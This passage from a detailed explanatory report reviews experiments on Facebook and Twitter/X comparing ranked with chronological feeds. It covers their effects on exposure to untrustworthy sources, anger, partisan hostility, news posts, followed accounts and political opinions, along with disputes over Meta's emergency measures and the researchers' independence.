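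The data do not fully support that conclusion. They describe Facebook users in general before, during and after the measures, and the news also changed in those months. The contested vote count could have sent people to established newspapers, which would have lowered the share of untrustworthy news even if the algorithm had stayed the same. A surge in false claims about the election could have raised that share and hidden part of the measures' effect. Meta has also not disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect. Another study from the partnership, which traced how posts spread through reshares, found that views of widely shared misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election, so some of the measures may have begun in October.

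Still, the objection is serious. If the untrustworthy share on the chronological feed is set at 100, the share on the ranked feed is 59.1. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 / 0.76), which is 22% below the chronological feed's share instead of 41%. If the same reduction began on 3 November, it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the gap without the measures would have been about 32%. To explain the whole gap, the measures would have had to cut the ranked feed's share by 41% throughout, or by about 73% over those 51 days.

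This calculation suggests that the emergency measures exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage but probably did not create it. However, it applies a figure for news links to a broader category of posts, and it assumes that the emergency measures did not affect the chronological feed.

### The reply, and what the objection affects

In their reply, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results applied to the algorithm Facebook used at the time and that readers should not extend them to other algorithms. They stood by their conclusions and noted that they had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote an accompanying editorial. He told the Wall Street Journal that no correction was warranted, but that he wanted people who cited the paper before the election to know of the concerns. Slashdot's *Science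 Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* excerpts the Journal's report.

The dispute matters most for source reliability. Guess and colleagues showed that a ranked feed can contain less content from sources repeatedly flagged for misinformation than a chronological one, but the size of the difference in ordinary times remains uncertain. The result also does not apply to Facebook today, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the program no longer produces new verdicts on American sources.

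The other findings on exposure are less in doubt. Bagchi and colleagues suggested that results for partisan news might also change if the same people see both misinformation and partisan news. But fewer posts from fringe sites would hardly explain why people spent less time on a chronological feed. If the measures also made the ranked feed more civil, the chronological feed's advantage in civility would have been larger without them.

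The null results for attitudes hold for the comparison the team made, but they are harder to judge for Facebook's everyday algorithm because nobody ran the same experiment against it. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports the closest evidence, from another of the partnership's experiments. Over three months around the election, researchers removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, which reduced exposure to such sources by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes on each platform changed measurably, even among people who had seen the most of this content, though the estimates for that group were less precise.

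That suggests a ranked feed with somewhat more of the kind of posts this experiment removed would not have changed opinions much either. But the experiment took place under the same emergency measures and removed only about 3 of the 250 posts a typical Facebook participant saw each day. In UTS's article, Rizoiu described it as extra cleaning on a platform Meta had already scrubbed.

### Independence by permission

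The dispute also raised the question of what researchers can learn from a company they depend on. Meta paid for the project but not for the academics' time. It agreed to reject research proposals only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the lead academics had final say over the papers' content. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

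Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years as its independent rapporteur and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later collaborations. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger agreed with both judgments and noted that Meta's press release uses the word "independent" 18 times.

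Wagner gave his reasons in an interview for Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched analyses run on a shared screen. Meta would not let them invent new features to test, which limited them to changes such as a chronological feed or a deactivated account. Meta also influenced the order of the papers by suggesting that the team start with the experiments, which its own researchers thought least likely to find large effects. Wagner also saw an innocent explanation for this suggestion, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish.

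Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information, so important facts could go unmentioned if nobody thought to ask. In one case, Meta turned down a team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that providing such data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding.

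Meta had announced the emergency measures publicly and told Thorp that it had been open about them, but according to Wagner the researchers did not discuss them much. Bagchi and colleagues added that academics must register their plans in advance while platforms can change their algorithms without telling anyone, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study. They did not show that Meta had done this, and the election itself gave Meta an obvious reason to introduce the measures.

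The academics also could not control how Meta presented the results. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the findings added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Stroud said this was "not the statement we would make", and Wagner thought it went beyond what the papers showed.

However, Meta had the data and controlled the feeds, so the partnership let Guess's team change the feeds of tens of thousands of people, record what they saw and match it to their survey answers. Guess called experiments on a platform "the holy grail" for research on social media and politics, and Wagner agreed that much of the work would have been impossible without the partnership. The Annenberg School for Communication announced two further papers from the project in October 2026.

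*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs, notes that testing a platform's features generally requires this kind of collaboration, which platforms seldom offer. Twitter was easier to study in one respect, because once users could switch between the two tabs, researchers could compare the feeds without asking the company to change anything.

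## February 2023: Twitter users rate posts from both feeds

In February 2023, researchers at Cornell Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, working without Twitter's help, asked 806 US users to rate individual posts from both of their own Twitter feeds (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Participants didn't have to switch feeds or change how they used Twitter, so the study shows how the top posts in each feed differed and how people immediately reacted to them, but not the effects of spending weeks on one feed.

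Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) called the study a randomized experiment in an earlier manuscript with the same title, but the published version calls it an algorithmic audit. The later term fits better because the study randomized only the order in which people saw the posts. The main estimates are the same in both versions, but many of the underlying percentages appear only in the manuscript.

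### How the comparison worked

The team recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people for online tasks. Participants had to be adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each person could take part once in each of four rounds between 11 and 27 February. The 806 participants completed 1,730 usable sessions in total, with 359 people taking part once and 169 taking part in all four rounds.

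In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten posts from the participant's ranked feed while hiding the page. At the same time, the team's software retrieved the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. A survey then showed the two sets mixed in random order, without advertisements. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds, and participants rated those only once.

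For every post, participants judged how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly they felt each emotion themselves. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they placed it on a scale from far left (−2) to far right (+2), and said whether it expressed hostility towards the Left or the Right. They also said whether the political post made them feel better or worse about people on each side.

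Each person rated posts from both feeds, as in a crossover design. The team averaged each person's ratings for each feed, took the difference, and averaged the differences across people. It reported the results in standard deviations of people's averages for the chronological feed. A post that a participant considered non-political scored zero on every political measure, so the effects on those measures cover all posts, including jokes and sports scores.

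### Older posts, fewer links and a lot of Elon Musk

The two sets of posts differed in many ways besides politics. The median post in the ranked feed was 15 hours old and had 744 likes, compared with 1.5 hours and 39 likes in the chronological feed. Posts averaged 0.40 links in the chronological feed and 0.11 in the ranked feed, a drop of about three quarters, which is close to what Bandy and Diakopoulos had found with automated accounts. The manuscript incorrectly describes this drop as almost a halving.

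News organisations lost the most exposure in the ranked feeds. Across all sessions, the Reuters account had 532 posts in the chronological feeds and 14 in the ranked ones, while the *New York Times* had 529 and 135. The researchers attribute this to how often news outlets post.

The chronological feeds contained 151 of Musk's posts, while the ranked feeds contained 1,387, roughly 8% of their total. No other account gained nearly as much. During the study, Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. If his posts were more partisan or hostile than average, some of the study's results reflect one account's prominence over two weeks.

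### More partisan, angrier and more hostile

Milli and colleagues defined a post's partisanship as its distance from the centre of the left–right scale, and counted a post as hostile if its author attacked the opposing political side. Partisanship and hostility were each 0.24 SD higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. On a scale from 0 to 2, average partisanship was 0.20 in the ranked feed and 0.15 in the chronological feed. Of all posts, 11.6% were hostile in the ranked feed and 8.5% in the chronological feed. The averages are low because most posts were not political.

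The differences are easier to see among political posts alone.

| Share of political posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | 52% | 62% |
| Author is hostile to the opposing side | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Moderate | 41% | 34% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Reader does not want posts like it | 16% | 22% |

These percentages come from the manuscript. Its supplement gives slightly lower figures for hostility, 37% and 44%. The anger figures include posts that readers found only slightly angry. The share of political posts that they found moderately or extremely angry rose from 19% to 27%.

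The ranked feed increased anger more than any other emotion. Across all posts, authors' expressed anger was 0.47 SD higher, sadness and anxiety were each a little over 0.2 SD higher, and happiness hardly differed. Readers also felt angrier (0.27 SD), the opposite of what the team had predicted. They had reasoned that a platform trying to bring people back would select posts that improve their mood. Readers felt slightly happier with the ranked posts (0.12 SD), but also slightly sadder and more anxious.

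Posts in the ranked feed made people feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08 SD. In each feed, about six in ten political posts left readers' feelings about the other side unchanged, while 34% in the chronological feed and 38% in the ranked feed made them feel worse.

These ratings apply to individual posts, most of which had no link, so they can differ from the slant of the news outlets in the same feed.

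### More posts from the other side

Ranking raised the share of political posts that came from the other side, contrary to the common worry that it traps people in a "filter bubble" of agreeable opinions. The table shows that this share was 16% in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. For every post from the other side, people saw about four from their own side in the chronological feed and three in the ranked feed. On Facebook in 2020, ranking had also increased both shares at the expense of the middle, but the reader's own side gained more.

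The increase on Twitter came entirely from left-leaning users, for whom the share of right-leaning posts doubled from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, left-leaning posts made up 21% of both feeds, although the far-left share rose from 4% to 8%. The sample was mostly left-leaning. With equal numbers of each group, the overall rise would have been from about 15% to 18%.

In the ranked feed, probably well over half of the political posts people saw from the other side were hostile to their own. Between 44% and 46% of all political posts were hostile, and 34% were hostile to the side the reader opposed, which leaves 10% to 12% that attacked the reader's own side. Most of those attacks presumably came from the other side, which supplied only 16% of political posts. That would explain how a ranked feed can show people more of the other side and still make them like it less.

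### What people react to and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. A ranked feed relies mainly on revealed preferences. If a man replies to a stranger's post to call it nonsense, the system treats his reply as a sign that he wants more posts like it, though he might say, if asked, that he never wants to see another.

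Twitter's internal experiments found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform, but participants wanted to see its posts only slightly more than those in the chronological feed. They wanted to see posts like 65% of those in the ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.06 SD. For political posts, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 SD, wanting 60% of its political posts compared with 56% of those in the ranked feed.

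Earlier studies had compared ranked feeds with posts from the accounts a user follows, which shows whether ranking adds anger beyond the user's choice of accounts. That comparison can't show whether the user wants the added anger, because a user might enjoy the angriest posts from those accounts and have no way of asking for more of them. Milli and colleagues tested this possibility by asking users about each post, and concluded that people's deliberate choices cannot fully explain what the algorithm selects.

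That conclusion seems right, but the gap is modest, as people still wanted most of the political posts in the ranked feed. Anger may not be the only reason they rejected more of them. The share of unwanted political posts rose by six percentage points and the share from the other side rose by five, so people may have rejected some posts simply because they came from opponents. Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may give answers they think reflect well on them.

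Later evidence from X is consistent with this. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users in September and October 2024 about their personal values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. They used a language model to detect the same values in posts from accounts these users followed, then checked which of those posts the ranked feed promoted.

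The posts available from followed accounts tended to match users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The values that ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), for whom it was slightly positive in a replication.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and Democrats replied mainly to posts that clashed with their values. Since the 2023 formula gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, arguing with a post could lead the feed to show more posts like it. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The team recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable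 value labels, from 149 people, and about 7% of these were replies. It did not test the mechanism experimentally.

### A simulated feed ordered by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used participants' answers to simulate a different feed. They scored the 20 or so posts that each person had rated, giving a post 1 point if the person wanted posts like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want posts like it. The ten posts with the highest scores formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

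People wanted nearly two thirds of the posts, so there were often more wanted posts than places in the feed. The team therefore tried a second version that took half a point off each hostile post's score. A hostile post that someone wanted still ranked above any post they were indifferent to, but it ranked below wanted posts that weren't hostile.

| Difference from the chronological feed, in SD | Twitter's ranked feed | Stated-preference feed | Stated-preference feed, hostile posts lose ties |
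|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The first version of the stated-preference feed removed most of the extra anger, partisanship and hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, mainly by showing fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Of the three feeds (chronological, ranked and stated-preference), it had the smallest share of political posts from opponents and the largest from allies. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side still made up 33% of political posts, compared with 34% in Twitter's ranked feed. People evidently minded hostility much less when it was aimed at their opponents. The feed's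 effect on feelings towards the other side was not significantly different from that of Twitter's ranked feed.

This result differs from earlier research on racial and religious groups on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. The difference may be because people see a preference for their own race or religion as a bias to correct, but a preference for their own political side as a considered choice.

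The second version avoided much of this drawback. It halved the share of political posts that attacked the reader's opponents, to 17%, without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. It also satisfied people's stated preferences just as well.

Both versions are simulations that the team did not plan in advance. The simulations used each person's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict answers for millions of posts that nobody has rated. Users answer surveys far less often than they like or reply, which makes prediction harder. The pool of posts was also tiny, and ranking by engagement had already picked about half of it. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used these feeds, so the study cannot show whether people would spend less time on them, which matters to a company that sells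 advertising.

### Who took part and who did the judging

About 78% of participants leaned towards the Democratic Party. Milli and colleagues compared their sample with Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey, and found that 56% of the sample identified as Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey, and 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%. The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the paper had given the survey figures as 41% for Democrats and 45% for ages 18 to 34.

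The sample's left-leaning majority affects some results more than others. Ranking made left-leaning and right-leaning users feel worse about the other side, by 0.16 and 0.20 SD respectively. But it raised the share of political posts that were hostile from 34% to 43% for left-leaning users and only from 45% to 48% for right-leaning ones, so the overall hostility figures mostly reflect the left-leaning majority. Participants also had to be willing to install a browser extension, and the team excluded sessions in which participants failed attention checks.

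The study also depended on participants' own judgment of what was angry, hostile or far right. A Democrat may find a Republican's post angrier than another Republican would, and ranking showed left-leaning users more posts from Republicans. To check for this, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the posts, and got usable answers for 24,998 of 28,301. By GPT-4's ratings, the ranked feed was 0.19 SD more partisan and 0.25 SD more hostile, close to the participants' ratings, and the increase in anger among political posts was even larger. GPT-4 was given only the text, without images or linked pages, and has biases. Still, the similar results make it unlikely that the differences arose only from how participants read their opponents' posts, though the researchers could not check participants' reports of their own feelings this way.

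### Why a reaction is not an attitude

The survey asked how each post made people feel about the Left and the Right. Adding up these answers over weeks of use would not measure a change in affective polarization, which is a lasting gap in warmth between the two sides. Someone may answer "worse" after reading an insulting post and soon forget it, and someone who already dislikes the other side may answer "worse" to five posts in a row without liking it any less afterward. Measuring a change requires asking people again later, as the Facebook experiment did when it found no measurable effect.

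The format could also have exaggerated or hidden effects. Participants had to consider every post, including ones they would normally have scrolled past, which probably strengthened their reactions. But because the two feeds were mixed, nobody saw ten angry posts in a row, so the survey could not detect any effect that builds up over a session. The results were similar when the team used only the first five posts from each feed, but people typically see about 30 in a session.

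As with Twitter's control group, the algorithm influenced the chronological feed. People follow accounts they discovered through the ranked feed, and authors may learn to write posts that rank highly, so the differences between the two feeds could understate how much ranking has changed what people see on Twitter.

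## Summer 2023: seven weeks on one feed, and political opinions

To test whether a feed can change people's politics, Gauthier and colleagues asked 4,965 US users of X to stick to one feed for several weeks between July and September 2023, and surveyed them before and after. They ran the study without the company's help.

The polling firm YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel and screened out 3,434 who did not use X at least several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 completed a first survey. During that survey, YouGov's software randomly assigned each person, with equal odds, to use either the ranked or the chronological feed until the study ended. People spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed and got two reminders to stick to it. They earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and completing a second survey.

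Participants were 50 years old on average, and two thirds used X at least once a day. Democrats made up 46%, independents 32% and Republicans 21%. In an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026), Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the four researchers, rejected the suggestion that the sample leaned too far left, citing a comparison with the American National Election Studies.

### Two experiments in one

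Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. An instruction to use the ranked feed therefore changed nothing for most people, but for about a quarter it meant switching ranking on. Random assignment produced four groups, which the team compared with this regression:

Y = α + β₁(started chronological × assigned ranked) + β₂(started ranked × assigned chronological) + β₃(started ranked) + controls + error

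Y is an outcome, such as a person's opinion of a politician. Each description in brackets equals 1 if it is true of the person and 0 otherwise.

| Group | People | Average outcome, leaving out controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological before and during the study | 626 | α |
| Switched from chronological to ranked | 580 | α + β₁ |
| Ranked before and during the study | 1,918 | α + β₃ |
| Switched from ranked to chronological | 1,841 | α + β₃ + β₂ |

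β₁ is the effect of switching ranking on, and β₂ is the effect of switching it off. Chance decided who switched, so both are experimental estimates. β₃ is different, because it compares people who had chosen different feeds for themselves. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram had no counterpart to β₁, since its participants all started on a ranked feed.

The controls are traits from the first survey, such as age, education, party and how often people used X. A machine-learning method picked the ones that mattered for each outcome. The results were similar without controls.

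In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some also ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed when it was recorded. The main estimates are intention-to-treat effects, which include people who strayed. The team also estimated effects for compliers by treating anyone who reported straying as a user of the other feed. If compliance was 85% in every group, use of the ranked feed differed between groups by 70 percentage points (85 − 15), so an effect of 0.12 SD becomes about 0.17 SD (0.12 / 0.7). Gauthier and colleagues describe the two sets of estimates as very similar.

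About 18% of those who completed the first survey never completed the second. Gauthier and colleagues put the loss at about 22%, probably because they also counted people who were assigned a feed but left before finishing the first survey. By their count, the loss was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). Judith Möller, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, found the difference striking and suspected that switching was awkward or inconvenient. The difference could be due to chance, since one at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if switching had no effect on the loss (P = 0.077).

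The team also tested how the results would change if the people who dropped out had unusual views. For example, if one group kept 79 of every 100 people and the other kept 77, they would remove the two most conservative people from the larger group, then repeat the test removing the two most liberal instead. They concluded that dropout did not drive their results.

### Opinions after seven weeks

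| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of priorities that are Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not have a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

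Switching ranking on raised the share of people's priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Each person's score could change only in steps of a third, so the rise is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping one other priority for one of these issues.

People who switched to the ranked feed were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2). They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). All three intervals exclude zero but are wide, so the true effects could be anywhere from one or two points to about ten.

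The researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index to guard against chance findings. This index moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the separate indices, policy priorities moved 0.11 SD, views on the Trump investigations 0.08 SD, and views on the war in Ukraine 0.12 SD towards what the team calls pro-Kremlin positions.

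These effects are small by the usual conventions, as Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, acknowledged to Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*. She added that they appeared after only seven weeks, while most people have used ranked feeds for years. The table gives no sign that the effects grow with longer use, since people who had used the ranked feed all along were about as conservative as those who had used it for seven weeks. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who choose different feeds may differ in other ways.

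Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The overall index moved 0.017 SD to the right. The published P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so the result excludes a leftward shift as large as the rightward shift from switching ranking on. Lack of data cannot explain the null result, because this half of the study had three times as many people as the other.

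Turning ranking on raised people's use of and engagement with X by 0.14 SD. Turning it off lowered them by 0.06 SD, though that drop was not statistically significant. Neither change measurably affected life satisfaction.

### Party loyalty did not change

The index of partisanship and affective polarization barely changed when ranking was switched on (−0.004 SD) or off (0.002 SD). The P value for switching on implies a confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 SD, much narrower than the intervals for opinions, partly because the team had asked the same questions in the first survey. The questions on policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine appeared only in the second survey, so the effects on those answers are differences between groups rather than measured changes in individuals.

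The null result covers only 3,337 people. It includes 1,059 of the 2,659 Republicans, independents and supporters of smaller parties, and 1,059 is about the number of Republicans in the sample. Most independents are therefore probably missing, perhaps because they have no party to feel warmer towards. The result supports the claim that ranking did not make partisans more hostile to each other, but it provides little evidence about independents.

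Möller considered the pattern typical of media research, in which media more often affect which issues people find important than which party they support or what values they hold. She had rarely seen evidence that using social media shifts attitudes on subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

The change in opinions came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers warned that the sample was too small for reliable comparisons by party. Only about a quarter of each group had started on the chronological feed, and only about half of those switched. The effect on views of the Trump investigations was largest for the least common criticisms, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it occurred mainly among loyal Trump supporters.

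### Fewer posts from news outlets

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts a person would see on each feed. The team collected 268,532 posts from each feed in total. They used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to label each post as liberal, conservative or neither, and to identify the type of account that posted it.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets, all | 26.7% | 11.3% |
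| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Political activists, all | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Ranking cut posts from news outlets by 58%, the largest change in the table. Liberal outlets lost 56% of their share, conservative outlets 59%, and the remaining outlets 58%. The balance between liberal and conservative outlets therefore stayed almost the same, and the ranked feed's tilt to the right came from other accounts.

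This measure counts a Reuters post without a link, which news density leaves out, but not a friend's link to a *New York Times* article, which news density includes. Still, the drop fits the earlier evidence that links were less common in ranked feeds, and it affected the accounts that post news professionally.

Roland Hodler, another of the researchers, said in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that he found it "shocking" how the algorithm promoted simplistic and often polarizing statements over high-quality journalism. Möller similarly said that people on the ranked feed saw less content that journalists had checked. Neither statement is based on a measurement of quality, because the team did not rate outlets for reliability. The outlets that lost exposure could include unreliable ones, and some activists' posts may have been accurate.

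The ranked feed was more conservative than the chronological one, although liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one. When the same person's two feeds were compared, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. Among the political posts Democrats saw, 5.4% were conservative in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the ranked feed. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4% and 54.2%.

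Democrats had the larger increase in conservative posts, yet their opinions barely moved. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that people mostly respond to messages that fit what they already believe, and that mainly those with doubts can be persuaded. That is plausible, and it means the amount of conservative content alone cannot explain who changed their mind.

Language models make errors when labelling posts. Errors that are equally common in both feeds make differences between the feeds harder to detect but don't create false ones. It would be worse if Llama 3 consistently misread popular posts in one direction, because the ranked feed contains many more of them. Its median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. The team compared the labels with human judgments and with a simpler classifier based on word counts, and reported that its findings on feed content held with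 another classifier. Labelling errors would not affect the survey results, but they could affect the evidence on how ranking might have a lasting effect.

### The accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues propose that ranking has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from activists they don't follow, and some users then follow these activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts, an effect Zhuravskaya calls a ratchet.

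To test this, the researchers collected 2,387 participants' lists of followed accounts after the second survey. People who had switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD, 0.03 to 0.31) and more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD, 0.05 to 0.32) than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow significantly more or fewer liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the types of account people followed.

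In raw numbers, conservative accounts rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, probably as an average share of the accounts people followed. For someone who follows 200 accounts, that would mean about seven more conservative ones. The paper's text describes the figures as the chance of following any conservative account, but the reported interval is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure of this many people, and the paper's regressions use shares.

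The extension recorded the chronological feed even for people who were using the ranked one, which allowed a second test. Any difference between the groups' chronological feeds must come from whom people follow or when they look, not from ranking itself. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on, a relative increase of 60%. The same comparison had shown no difference before the experiment.

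This is good evidence that ranking changes what people see after they stop using it, though the groups were small. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, about 70 people switched from it to the ranked feed.

The evidence does not show that following these accounts changed anyone's opinions. By the second survey, people who had switched ranking on had both the ranked feed and the new follows, and either could have influenced them. Widmer called this explanation a "proposed mechanism", whereas the University of St.Gallen summary states as fact that the follows explain the asymmetry. Comparing people who followed new activists with people who did not would not show whether the follows changed opinions, because people already moving to the right may be more likely to follow conservative activists.

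The loss of news posts could also have contributed to the change in opinions. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm silences traditional media and more radical voices take their place. Zhuravskaya said that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fall in news from the effect of the rise in conservative posts, and that doing so would require an algorithm the researchers control.

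In the group that switched ranking off, however, feeds gained posts from both liberal outlets (0.50 SD) and conservative ones (0.28 SD), while the share of conservative content did not change significantly. Their opinions did not change. If losing news posts had been enough to shift opinions to the right, one might expect regaining them to shift opinions at least a little to the left. This counts somewhat against the loss of news as the main cause, although people may respond differently to gaining and losing news.

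### Checking the asymmetry

The study did not directly test whether the ranked feed's effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, because no participant started on the chronological feed, spent seven weeks on the ranked one and then went back. The researchers inferred persistence from other participants, who had used the ranked feed before the study and whose opinions did not change when they switched to the chronological one. Zhuravskaya said that the team cannot claim to know how long the effect lasts. Some accounts go further than this evidence. Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, and T-invariant's introduction calls the shift irreversible.

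A significant effect in one group and none in another does not prove that the two effects differ, so the team also tested for symmetry. If switching ranking off undid the effect of switching it on, β₁ and β₂ would add up to zero. For the overall index, they add up to about 0.14 SD (0.124 + 0.017). Because the two estimates come from different people, the published P values are enough to calculate a rough interval for the sum, about 0.05 to 0.24 SD. Symmetry is therefore unlikely for opinions. For engagement, the sum is 0.085 SD and the interval includes zero, so there is no clear asymmetry.

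The team also tested whether β₁ equals β₃, which would mean that seven weeks of ranking bring people to the level of long-term users. The group averages fit this well. On Zelensky, for instance, the three groups with any recent experience of the ranked feed were all between 40% and 41%, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed was at 33.4%.

Persistence would produce that pattern, but the pattern also makes the finding depend heavily on one group of 626 people. The table would look much the same if those people happened to be unusually liberal. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, and adjusting for party and other traits barely changed the results. Even so, a replication with a larger chronological group would be more useful than any further analysis of these data.

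The registered plan is of limited help in judging how likely a chance finding is. *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), registered in May before recruitment began, lists activity on Twitter, well-being and political attitudes as the main outcomes, and gives Ukraine as an example of a current event. The public part of the entry describes two groups, one for each feed, and does not mention analysing people separately by the feed they started on, though the private part may.

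Without the split, the study would have compared everyone assigned to the ranked feed with everyone assigned to the chronological one, and would have reported no significant effect on political opinions. Combining the two published estimates, weighted by the size of each half, gives a difference of about 0.02 SD on the overall index, with an interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.06.

The split is still reasonable, because the same instruction changed some people's feeds and not others', and the team randomized people within both halves. But Widmer told Dolan that the researchers had expected some effect on attitudes, though not one so clearly in one direction. The asymmetry is therefore better treated as an unexpected finding that needs confirming.

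Another possible explanation is that the two halves contained different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, and more of them were white (82% compared with 77%), had a college education (63% and 56%) and used X for hard news (73% and 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each half to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also used people's traits to predict which feed they would have started on, and found that this prediction, unlike their actual starting feed, was not related to the size of the effects.

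Neither check covers traits the survey did not measure. The researchers suggest that people who want more control, for example, might both choose the chronological feed and respond differently to the ranked one. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern to Science Media Centre Spain, though she considered the study some of the most solid experimental evidence so far.

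Another difficulty is that many of the chronological users had probably used the ranked feed before, since it had been Twitter's default for years. If ranking has lasting effects, these users should already have carried some of them into the study. They may not have done so if they had left the ranked feed early, followed few accounts while using it, or used an older algorithm with a different influence. Participants were asked which feed they used before the experiment, but not how long they had used it.

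### The owner or the audience

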